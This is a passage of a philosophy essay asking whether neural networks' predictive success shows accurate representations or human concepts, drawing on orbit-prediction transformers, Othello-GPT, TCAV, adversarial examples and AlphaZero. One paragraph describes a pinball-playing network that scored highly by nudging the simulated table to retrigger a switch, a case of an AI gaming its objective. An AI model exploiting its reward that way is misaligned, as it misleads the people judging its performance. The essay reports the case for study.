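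For agents like these, premise (b) looks secure, because nothing can succeed at so many multi-step goals without accurate information about its environment. AlphaFold 2 is not such an agent, since it answers one kind of question and doesn't pursue a sequence of goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that aims only at immediate outcomes can be optimal even if the probabilities can't be inferred from its choices. Their theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole state, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes this restriction.

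A more basic limit is that the theorem concerns the agent's policy, its mapping from situations and goals to actions. It would hold equally for an agent that looked up every action in an enormous table. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The theorem therefore supports a claim about what information the policy contains, but does not show how the agent is organised internally. It still sets a stricter standard for what counts as a model than the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often cite for the claim that whatever controls a system must model it. Richens and colleagues object that the 1970 theorem would count even a policy of doing the same thing in every state as a model.

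### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, present evidence against premise (b). They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the positions of planets. The training data covered 10 million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). On solar systems it had not seen, the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

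Johannes Kepler could predict orbits by treating them as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on masses and distance, and he could solve many other problems with the same law. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their network, which could also predict orbits, had made the same step from prediction to the underlying law. They used a method they call an inductive bias probe, which trains the network further on a little data from a new task and examines how it fills in the rest. The probe used 100 small synthetic datasets, in which each output was a simple function of the planets' masses, relative velocities and relative positions. They compared the network with an oracle, a simple model with direct access to those quantities. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits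 in similar states.

Next, they gave the network the true gravitational forces at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, and it predicted the remaining forces poorly. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out the distance and the second mass. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when it was run on the oracle's predictions.

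The results for Othello were similar. Networks trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move about 90% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues trained them further to reproduce the board, the predicted boards were often wrong but frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true board. On new tasks, the networks also tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. These results qualify the earlier finding that a probe can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, because a network can carry information about the whole board and still rely on coarser information, such as which moves are legal, when it learns a new task.

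Whether the orbit network shows that a system can predict well without representing accurately depends on what the network is supposed to represent. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had divided space. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly (R² of about 0.86), so it lacked the precise distances that the law of gravity requires.

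Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on simplified orbits with continuous coordinates, and varied how many past positions each network received. In networks that received 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the forces with only about 0.9. In networks that received just two, probes recovered the forces with an R² of about 0.999 and the dimensions of the ellipse with about 0.9. The networks that received 100 positions also made better predictions.

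In this experiment, the networks that predicted better had a less fundamental picture. They represented the forces less precisely, but they were accurate about the paths, because Kepler's ellipses describe the orbits accurately. Vafa and colleagues trained a different network, so nobody has shown that theirs contained ellipses. Rowbottom and his co-authors define accuracy relative to the "task-related" target. The orbit network is a clear counterexample to premise (b) if that target is gravity, but it may not be one if the target is the planet's path. Freeborn takes an intermediate position in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), arguing that deep networks often have internal models that track real regularities, but that these models are misaligned with the symbols of scientific theories and unify little.

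The results of Richens and Vafa are compatible, partly because they concern different kinds of "world model". Richens and colleagues use the term for a set of probabilities for what happens next, which is close to what the orbit network supplies, while Vafa and colleagues use it for a description of the underlying state that also serves new tasks. Success on a single task is weaker evidence of accurate representation than success on many, because a narrow predictor can lack much of what a general one needs.

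### Whether selection explains success

A critic can accept the probabilities and still look for another explanation of success. Van Fraassen compares science to natural selection and argues that the success of surviving theories is no surprise, because scientists discard theories that fail. Training a network is an even clearer case of selection, since each step moves the weights in whichever direction reduces the loss. Jarrett Leplin replied that strict selection explains why Wimbledon finalists as a group are great tennis players, but explaining why a particular finalist is great requires facts about things like technique and fitness.

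Rowbottom and his co-authors apply this reply to AlphaFold 2. If an exact copy had appeared on DeepMind's servers by chance, without any training, it would predict protein shapes just as well. Something about its present state must therefore explain its success. That is right, but on classical teleosemantics the accidental copy, like Swampman, would succeed without representing anything. Defenders of the argument would do better to rely on theories that tie content to a system's present structure or causal links.

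In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) give the selection objection a new basis. Many philosophers say that a theory predicts evidence only if nobody built the theory to fit it; otherwise the theory accommodates the evidence. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that training selects a network for patterns in the data, not for individual inputs. A correct answer on a new input is therefore an accommodation to the extent that the input contains patterns from the training data.

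One image network was trained to recognise breast cancer metastases in small patches of lymph node tissue from a Dutch hospital. The probability that it ranked a random metastatic patch above a random non-metastatic one was 0.98 on unseen slides from the same hospital, and 0.94 on 34,904 patches from a second hospital that prepared and stained its slides differently.

They also gave each patch from the second hospital a "prediction score", its average distance from the nearest training patches, measured in the network's last layer of features. A score of 0 means a perfect match with training patches, and 1 means no overlap with any. With ten neighbours, the median was 0.11 for patches that the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. Scores were also low for ESM-2, a protein model with 650 million parameters. It filled in hidden parts of 300 proteins that had entered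 a database about five years after its training data ended, and its 5,583 correct answers had a median score of 0.17.

Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that most correct outputs are mainly accommodations, which leaves defenders of the AI argument with a dilemma. If only pure predictions count as success, networks almost never succeed. If accommodations also count, training already explains the success, so it would not be a miracle even if the network's representations were inaccurate.

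Their score is an imperfect measure of novelty because it depends on which differences between inputs the network detects. If the network doesn't detect what is new about an image, the image will score as familiar. New patches from the first hospital scored almost the same as those from the second. Leplin's reply also applies to the second half of the dilemma. Pizzochero and Ratti explain the success at the second hospital by patterns that both sets of slides share, which they take to be the marks of metastases. This explanation is close to saying that the network succeeds because it is accurate.

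The hospital test is more useful as a guide to premise (b). A network that relied on the first hospital's staining method could do as well as an accurate one on new slides from that hospital, so success there is fairly likely without accuracy. Such a network would probably do worse at the second hospital. Pizzochero and Ratti regard success under such changes as good evidence that a network has found the patterns that matter.

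### False theories that predict well

Some successful theories have been false, which counts against premise (b). Ptolemy's astronomy placed a motionless earth at the centre, yet it correctly predicted when the outer planets would seem to reverse direction. Musgrave, building on a suggestion by J. J. C. Smart, replies that the true theory explains this success. The outer planets seem to go backwards when the earth overtakes them as it orbits the sun. Ptolemy's system predicted these reversals because one part of it, an additional circular motion for each planet, was timed to reproduce the effect of the earth's real motion.

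Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune also relied on a false assumption. Using a numerical rule called the Titius–Bode law, he assumed that the unknown planet's orbit was about twice as wide as that of Uranus, but the true ratio is about 1.6. Rowbottom and his co-authors can accept such cases because they claim accuracy only for the machinery as a whole. By the same reasoning, a successful network may contain many parts that are as wrong as the Titius–Bode law, and we could not tell which ones from its success.

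In *Machine Learning, Interpretability and the Scientific Realism Debate*, Votsis makes a related point about pruning, the removal of parameters from a network. Pruned networks can be less than a fifth of the original size and at least as accurate. A realist can take this as a sign that the large network contained some truth along with unnecessary complexity, while an anti-realist can answer that the large network succeeded without being close to the truth.

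Dawid (2018), in *The No Miracles Argument without Scientific Realism*, instead explains scientific success by strong limits on how many theories fit the available data. If few theories fit, the one scientists find is likely to keep predicting well, whether or not it is true. This explanation is harder to apply to neural networks, because they can fit the same training data in many ways that give different predictions on new cases.

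### Naked prediction

Some critics question whether science needs the explanation at all. In *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, Hooker and Hooker (2018) use the term "naked predictions" for outputs that come without any account of what exists. They ask why science would still want theories if such predictions were accurate enough for every practical purpose. The usual answers include that theories are simpler, carry over from one solar system to another and unify separate fields. An anti-realist can reply to each that a good enough predictor would deliver the same results. Hooker and Hooker see a possible exception in systems whose behaviour changes abruptly, where a computer's rounding errors might matter, but they do not regard this as settled. They defend realism on the ground that understanding what the world consists of is valuable in itself.

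They also imagine that Newton had no law of gravity, but had a machine-learning system trained on astronomical data and could study its internal states. He would probably have found numerical relationships that took hundreds of pages to print. The machine could use them, but he could not. This is compatible with the no-miracles argument, since those pages might represent gravity accurately in a form that no person could follow.

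Someone who wants only predictions can also reject the argument, as van Fraassen does, by not asking why the predictions are right. This position is hard to hold for anyone who must decide whether to trust a network in new conditions. For instance, the tissue classifier's results at a second hospital depend on whether it has been recognising metastases or the first hospital's stain.

### Quasi-representations

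Two of the three philosophers behind the AI argument now defend a weaker version of it. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026), in *Explaining AI’s successes*, argue that predictive success supports the existence of hidden "quasi-representations", which would count as representations if they were also about something. A talk on the same idea, *What’s hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, presents it as a response to two doubts about whether the earlier AI argument was as plausible as the traditional one.

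The internal states of the accidental copy of AlphaFold 2 would have the same structure and effects as the original's, though whether they are about proteins depends on one's theory of content. If the original has quasi-representations, so does the copy, and they can explain the success of both. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel's own example is GraphCast, an AI system that forecasts the weather worldwide. They say even an anti-realist can accept the new conclusion, since quasi-representation can be understood in a very thin sense.

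The weaker conclusion is at least as probable as the original, because any system that accurately represents its subject also quasi-represents it. It may also be nearly trivial, though Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel defend it against that charge. Pizzochero and Ratti take a quasi-representation to be roughly a compressed description of regularities in the data. If any regularity counts, a network can hardly succeed without a quasi-representation, and premise (b) is true almost by definition. The orbit network would then have quasi-representations, but that would not show whether they correspond to ellipses, forces or a collection of rules of thumb.

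### What the AlphaFold 2 case leaves open

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel conceded a similar limit in 2024. AlphaFold 2 works in two main stages. The first, the Evoformer, uses the sequences of evolutionarily related proteins and known structures to produce a hypothesis about the protein's shape, including which parts lie close together. The second turns this hypothesis into positions in space, and the system refines the result repeatedly. AlphaFold 2's designers chose this arrangement and built in geometrical constraints, such as the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two combined.

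People know in outline what each stage of AlphaFold 2 is for, and few would deny that the system represents the positions of atoms. They know much less about what its learned parameters contribute. Rowbottom and his co-authors think it reasonable to suppose that the system applies many statistical laws about how pieces of structure relate to one another, but its opacity makes this hard to check. If their argument is sound, AlphaFold 2 represents proteins accurately, but the argument doesn't show how. The system's predictive success would support that conclusion whether it relied on principles that biochemists already use or on regularities for which they have no concepts.

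## The step from accurate representation to human concepts

Even if predictive success shows that a network represents its subject accurately, it doesn't follow that the network has human concepts. To support that further conclusion, human concepts would have to explain the success better than the other features a network could rely on.

### Four ways to tell a sweater from a shoe

Freiesleben imagines a network that sorts pictures of sweaters from pictures of shoes. It could use four kinds of feature:

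- *Defining features*, such as the shape that makes something a sweater.
- *Predictive features that people use*, such as pleats or shoelaces. These are good cues, although a shoe without laces is still a shoe.
- *Predictive features that people do not use*, such as a fine texture typical of sweaters.
- *Accidents of the dataset*, such as a background colour that happens to go with sweaters in one collection of pictures.

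Shape and shoelaces are human concepts, but a texture that nobody has a concept of can be just as reliable a guide. A background colour is reliable only within the collection, but engineers often test a network on pictures from the same collection, so a network that depends on the background can look accurate. A network may also combine all of these features. Freiesleben speculates that, for prediction alone, there are probably many more useful concepts that people don't use than ones they do.

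Freiesleben and König give two reasons to doubt that training leads networks to human concepts. The first is that people share concepts partly because they have to talk to one another about the world, which a classifier doesn't have to do in training. The second is that people face many different tasks, while a classifier has only one and may be able to do it with a shortcut. The first reason is weaker for language models, because they learn from text that people wrote to communicate.

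*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. The paper argues that research on network mechanisms cannot succeed unless this is true. That gives researchers a reason to hope the conjecture is true, but it isn't evidence that it is. Even if it is true, the networks may use concepts that people could learn but don't yet have.

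### Why success barely separates the rivals

Suppose that there are only two hypotheses about the sweater classifier: either it uses human concepts, or it uses textures that nobody has a concept for. Each starts with a probability of 0.5. The classifier would probably succeed either way, with a probability of 0.9 if it uses human concepts and 0.8 if it uses textures. When it does succeed, Bayes's theorem gives:

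P(human concepts | success) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53

Predictive success raises the probability that the units match human concepts only from 0.50 to 0.53. The no-miracles argument assumes that inaccurate systems seldom succeed, but here the system is also accurate under the rival hypothesis.

Ten independent successes on the test would raise the figure to about 0.76, but successes on similar pictures are not independent. A texture detector that has correctly sorted a thousand sweaters will probably sort the next one correctly too, so another such success adds almost no evidence that the unit matches the human concept.

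A better test could use a picture for which the hypotheses predict different answers, such as a sweater whose surface looks like shoe leather. If the classifier would answer "sweater" with a probability of 0.9 when it relies on shape, and 0.1 when it relies on texture, then the answer "sweater" would raise the probability that it relies on shape from 0.50 to 0.90. In practice, this kind of evidence often favours texture. Freiesleben cites research suggesting that image networks rely more on complex textures than on shape, and more on local shapes than on the overall outline.

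### Transfer learning

Engineers who need a new image classifier usually take a network that has already learned from a large collection such as ImageNet and train it a little further on the new task. This practice, called transfer learning, works very well even with few new images.

The success of transfer learning is evidence against the hypothesis that networks learn only accidental correlations. If a network had learned only which backgrounds went with which labels in one dataset, reusing its layers on another would hardly help. Freiesleben concludes that the features must capture patterns that are useful across tasks.

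However, successful transfer learning doesn't show whether a network has learned human concepts or predictive textures, because both can carry over to new pictures. It also doesn't rule out reliance on accidental correlations. The classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow could have had many reusable features and still relied on the snow for that decision.

### Concept activation vectors

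Been Kim and colleagues introduced a more direct test in 2018, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). To find out whether the concept "red" affects how a classifier recognises fire engines, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Collect some pictures that contain red and some that do not.
2. Run them through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the red pictures, is the concept activation vector.
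4. Shift the activations for a picture a little along this vector, and see whether the network's score for "fire engine" changes.

For example, suppose the layer has two units and the vector for "red" is (0.6, 0.8). For one picture, the fire-engine score rises by 3 for each 1 added to the first unit's activation and falls by 1 for each 1 added to the second's. Moving 0.1 along the vector then changes the score by 0.1 × (3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8) = 0.1, so adding "red" slightly raises the fire-engine score for this picture. The researcher can repeat the calculation for other pictures.

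The vector is a direction in the layer, so the method doesn't require a single unit for red. It tests whether the direction corresponds to the concept and whether the output depends on it, which are roughly Freiesleben's two conditions for representation. Kim and colleagues found that colours such as red influenced the classification of fire engines, and that one network associated aprons with women. These results suggest that some human concepts, including unwelcome ones, affect how image networks behave.

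Like a probe, the vector is only as precise as the examples used to build it. A vector meant to represent "basketball" may instead represent "orange", in which case TCAV would be measuring the effect of the colour on the output. TCAV also requires examples of the concept, so researchers cannot use it to look for concepts that people lack. A researcher could find a dozen human concepts in a network this way without learning how much the network's output depends on anything else.

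### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered to provoke a wrong answer. In the best-known one, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) classified a photograph as a panda, then classified it as a gibbon with greater confidence after researchers added noise too faint for people to notice. Other researchers printed a small patch that made classifiers label the objects next to it as toasters.

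Freiesleben argues that such attacks would be impossible if networks had learned all the human concepts for their task and nothing else. The noise might work because of a fault in the network, but it might also change a feature that is a good guide to the right answer in ordinary photographs.

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested this second possibility. They altered training pictures just enough to make a network misclassify them, for instance a dog as a cat, and then relabelled each picture with the wrong answer. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified ordinary, correctly labelled ones much better than chance, so the faint alterations must have contained real information about categories such as cats. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that networks learn both features that people use and predictive features that people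 do not.

Later studies disagree about how alien these features are. Zhou and Firestone found in 2019 that people could predict the wrong labels networks would give to some adversarial pictures. The philosopher Cameron Buckner added that the comparison with people is unfair, because a classifier's fixed list of labels has no option for a panda with something odd about it. Boge replies that these experiments covered only a selection of adversarial pictures. He points to networks trained to withstand one kind of attack that still failed against another, such as simulated snow. Heavier snow did not always cause more errors, although it hid more of the object from people.

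Buckner also distinguishes artefacts from real patterns in the data that only non-human processing detects. Nobody has worked out how many of the features belong to each group, or whether people could learn to understand them.

A network that has the same features as people may still weigh them differently. Freiesleben points out that a panda's shape should count for more than a patch of gibbon-like texture. The panda example is therefore compatible with a network that has a concept of panda shape but gives more weight to texture.

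### Mine or theirs in Othello

The board game Othello allows a cleaner test, because researchers know what an accurate network must track. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a model whose activations let a probe read the board. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, giving it only the list of squares played, such as A4 and H6. On new games, its preferred move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it had not simply memorised games, they trained another copy on data that left out every game that began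 with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues first tried linear probes, which classify each square as black, white or empty from weighted sums of activations. These probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. The 1.7% error rate that Goldstein and Levinstein cite came from nonlinear probes, which combine activations in more complicated ways. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that such a flexible probe may compute the board state itself instead of reading it from the network. However, the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained copy of the network, which makes this concern less serious.

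Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, instead of by colour. With these labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75.0% when the labels were black, white and empty.

The large difference has a simple mathematical explanation. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc's colour is then c = m × t, where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe would need a sum am + bt + k that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

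- For black discs, a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0. Adding these gives k > 0.
- For white discs, a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0. Adding these gives k < 0.

No k meets both requirements. A linear probe therefore can't extract a square's colour from one direction for ownership and another for whose turn it is, even though together they contain all the information about colour. On average, about half the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 75% of the time, which is close to the actual figure.

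Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network's moves depended on these directions. In each of 1,000 positions, they added a vector to the activations to change the network's representation of who owned one disc. The network's top predictions then averaged 0.10 errors against the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the added vector. The ownership directions therefore affect the network's predictions, which a probe alone could not have shown.

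"Mine or theirs" is a familiar human concept, so Othello-GPT supports the claim that a network can learn a human concept without being told about it. A researcher who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have missed this concept. But the rules of Othello depend on the distinction between one's own discs and the opponent's, so any accurate predictor of legal moves must track something equivalent. Recognising leopards involves no such rules, so success at Othello is a poor guide to which concepts a network needs to classify photographs.

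Researchers often describe Othello-GPT as having a "world model". *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of networks trained on Othello variants with conflicting rules, gives a common working definition of a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state, which here is the board. A network could meet this definition by representing the colour of each disc, or by representing whose turn it is and whether each disc belongs to the player about to move. Evidence that a network has a world model therefore doesn't settle which concepts it uses.

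*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that linear representations of the board appear even in single-layer transformers and become stronger with depth.

But the board representation does not explain everything Othello-GPT does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the full board. They suggest it may use simpler cues late in the game, such as whether an empty square is surrounded by the player's own discs. Altering the board representation still changed the network's moves in these positions, so it may use both the board and these cues.

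### AlphaZero's chess concepts

The rules of chess don't mention most of the concepts that strong players use, such as king safety or piece mobility. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without training on human games. If it developed the concepts of human chess players, it did not copy them from people. An image classifier, by contrast, learns from labels that are human concepts.

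McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to look for such concepts in AlphaZero's network. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written rules for scoring positions, and defined 116 more themselves. Many became readable from the network's activations, often after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The probes generally did much worse on the raw board or on an untrained network, so training had made this information easier to read.

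McGrath and colleagues also tried to reproduce AlphaZero's estimate of who would win, using only the difference in how many of each piece the two players had. The best-fitting weights settled near the values in ordinary chess books, where a queen is worth about nine pawns. AlphaZero had apparently learned on its own roughly how much each piece matters.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that these probes show correlation, not causation. The distinction matters for one of Stockfish's concepts, the imbalance between the two sides' pieces. Probes could read it from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last layer before the outputs, and it contributed almost nothing to predicting AlphaZero's evaluations, so the network contained information about this human concept but apparently didn't use it directly to judge positions.

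The match with human concepts was also weaker in some respects late in training and in the later layers. As AlphaZero improved late in training, Stockfish's score for threats became harder to predict from its activations. When McGrath and colleagues broke the activations down into recurring patterns without using chess labels, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in these later layers that people might not have. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves. For each position, they compared the activations z⁺ along the continuation it chose with the activations z⁻ along a worse one. They then looked for a vector v with few non-zero entries such that, at each step:

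v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Such a vector describes something the chosen plan has more of than the alternative. That might be a familiar idea or a quirk of one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered the candidates twice. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each vector, and kept the vector only if this helped it find the full version's moves in new examples. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because those vectors were not clearly easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games.

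Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They next studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles, without seeing any description of the concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. Their results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

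In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero's line attacked with the bishop first, provoking a pawn move that drove it back to that same square. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of the opponent's king, which in AlphaZero's calculations made it worthwhile to give up the queen a few moves later. Players already know how to provoke a weakness and when to sacrifice a queen, but AlphaZero combined the two ideas in a surprising way.

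Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and looking at AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the players to consider stranger moves. The test for novelty also relies on games people have played, so it can't exclude ideas that some players knew but had little chance to use. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that success at chess requires only the concepts people already had.

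They also show that people can understand a concept that isn't a human concept. The grandmasters appear to have learned to use some of AlphaZero's concepts, but Freiesleben's definition of a human concept also requires communicating about them, which is harder. Schut and colleagues warn that their verbal descriptions may not fully capture the concepts.

### The Actually Smart Hans problem

Chess players can learn from AlphaZero's moves because the game provides a clear measure of success and experts can study examples. Scientists may not be able to learn from a network in the same way. In Boge's Actually Smart Hans problem, they have correct predictions but lack the concepts to understand why the network succeeds or to build their own theory.

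Some scientific networks seem to use familiar concepts. In 2018, Chang and colleagues trained a network to pick out simulated particle collisions that involved a hypothetical particle. They reweighted the data to remove information about the particle's mass. In one version of the simulation, the network then did no better than chance. In another, they also had to remove information about the angles at which particles scattered to get the same result. The network had received neither quantity directly, yet its success depended on information about both.

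Another network, SciNet, learned to predict the position of a swinging pendulum after passing its observations through a layer of only three units. One unit's activation matched the strength of the damping, another matched the spring constant in the pendulum's equation, and the third was hardly active. Boge points out that researchers could recognise these quantities because they already knew what to plot the activations against. If SciNet had found a quantity that physics lacks, the same plots would have shown only that the units didn't match anything familiar.

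A feature that people can't name may be an accident of the training environment rather than a discovery, though. Boge also describes a network that played a pinball video game better than people by nudging the table so that the ball triggered the same switch over and over. A real machine would have stopped the game after a few strong nudges. To someone who saw only the score, this trick would have looked like deep knowledge of pinball. Researchers need evidence from new conditions to tell whether an unfamiliar feature is an insight or an accident.

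### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose that people coin new words for the concepts machines use. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", a unit in a language model whose activation correlated fairly well with whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it "sentiment" encourages researchers to assume it matches the human concept. Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has yet worked out.

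They assume that people and machines form different concepts, so their paper is not independent evidence for that claim. They also consider the opposite view, that larger models trained on more data will come to share human concepts. They think the gap may have narrowed while machines were approaching human ability, but that superhuman systems will probably widen it. Their example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts and, according to the paper, people still don't understand the idea behind it.

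A critic could answer that existing words can describe any concept if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues agree this may be possible but argue that long descriptions are hard to combine. People can form "houseboat" and "courthouse" only because they have the word "house".

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on Gemma, a small language model from Google. They added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that stands for that word. The training examples paired requests for, say, a "[new word] answer" with one-sentence answers. After training, the model reliably gave very short answers when a prompt included the word.

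When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to Gemini, a larger Google model, reduced the median length from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because people would not normally use it to ask for brevity.

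The concept in this case is an ordinary human one, and only its connection with the word "lack" is strange. The experiment therefore shows that a familiar word can have an unfamiliar effect on a model, but not that the model has a concept people don't have. A harder case in the same study comes closer to a machine concept. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers that would have a higher probability under a stronger Gemini model. People can measure that property with the stronger model, but ordinary language has no word for it.

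## Identical outputs from different internal features

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still respond to different features inside, so someone who sees only the outputs can't tell which features a network has. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses equally well. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, a shopper spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples.

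The French physicist Pierre Duhem described one form of the problem early in the twentieth century. A hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with other assumptions, such as how the instruments work. A failed prediction therefore shows that something in the combination is wrong, but not which part. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and inferred that there was an unseen planet, Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, astronomers proposed another planet, which they named Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the orbit. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge. He pictured a person's beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges, so that one can keep any belief by changing enough of the others.

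Contrastive underdetermination is a different form of the problem, in which the evidence for one theory supports a rival theory equally well. The philosopher Kyle Stanford describes it in *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* (2023) as the possibility of more than one account of the hidden workings behind well-confirmed phenomena. In a neural network, the outputs correspond to the phenomena and the hidden layers to the workings.

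Philosophers disagree about how serious a problem underdetermination is for science. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, argues that the general thesis rests on a poor account of inductive reasoning. Worrall (2011), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, grants that one can always construct a rival theory that fits the existing data, but sees no reason to think the data support it equally well. Full empirical equivalence is a much stricter standard, because the rivals must share every observable consequence. Networks can meet a similar standard, since it is easy to build two that give the same output for every possible input. But anyone with a network's weights can also examine its hidden layers, which provide evidence that the outputs don't.

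### The sum-and-difference network

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. It is linear, which means that each layer computes only weighted sums. The inputs are 1 or 0 for whether an animal is striped and whether it is four-legged, and the outputs should repeat them. In the plain version of the network, one hidden unit carries "striped" and the other "four-legged". In the mixed version, the hidden units carry the sum and the difference of the two inputs:

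s = x₁ + x₂ and d = x₁ − x₂

The next layer then undoes the mixing:

y₁ = (s + d)/2 and y₂ = (s − d)/2

| Animal | Input | Plain hidden layer | Mixed hidden layer | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasp | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Zebra | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Goldfish | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The two versions also give the same output for every other pair of numbers, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. But the mixed version has no unit for stripes. The sum unit counts how many of the two properties an animal has, and the difference unit is 0 for a zebra, which has both.

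Ablation does distinguish the two versions. Switching off the striped unit in the plain version changes the output for a wasp from (1, 0) to (0, 0) but does not change the output for a dog. Switching off the sum unit in the mixed version changes both outputs, the wasp's to (0.5, −0.5) and the dog's to (−0.5, 0.5).

A linear probe could read "striped" perfectly from either hidden layer, because (s + d)/2 recovers it. By Freiesleben's two conditions, both versions represent the human concept "striped", but the plain version does so in a single unit and the mixed version in a direction. In this example, the only thing the outputs don't settle is whether a single unit represents the concept.

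The same trick works for any linear network. If W₁ holds the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it, the output for input x is W₂W₁x. For any matrix Q that has an inverse,

W₂W₁ = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)

so a network can apply Q in one layer and undo it in the next. The rows of Q in the example are (1, 1) and (1, −1). There are infinitely many other choices, and nearly all of them mix the units. Even where a theorem on linear identifiability applies, matching outputs fix the last hidden layer only up to a linear change like this one.

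### Which changes survive in nonlinear networks

Most networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit's total. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. In the mixed network, the difference unit's total for a dog is −1, so ReLU sets its activation to 0 and the next layer outputs (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 1). The plain network still works because its totals are never negative.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) lists changes that leave a ReLU network's outputs exactly the same. One is reordering the units in a layer, as long as each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. Another is multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α, which works because max(0, αz) = α max(0, z). Neither change mixes two units, so a unit that responds to stripes still does, though its position in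 the layer or the scale of its activation may change.

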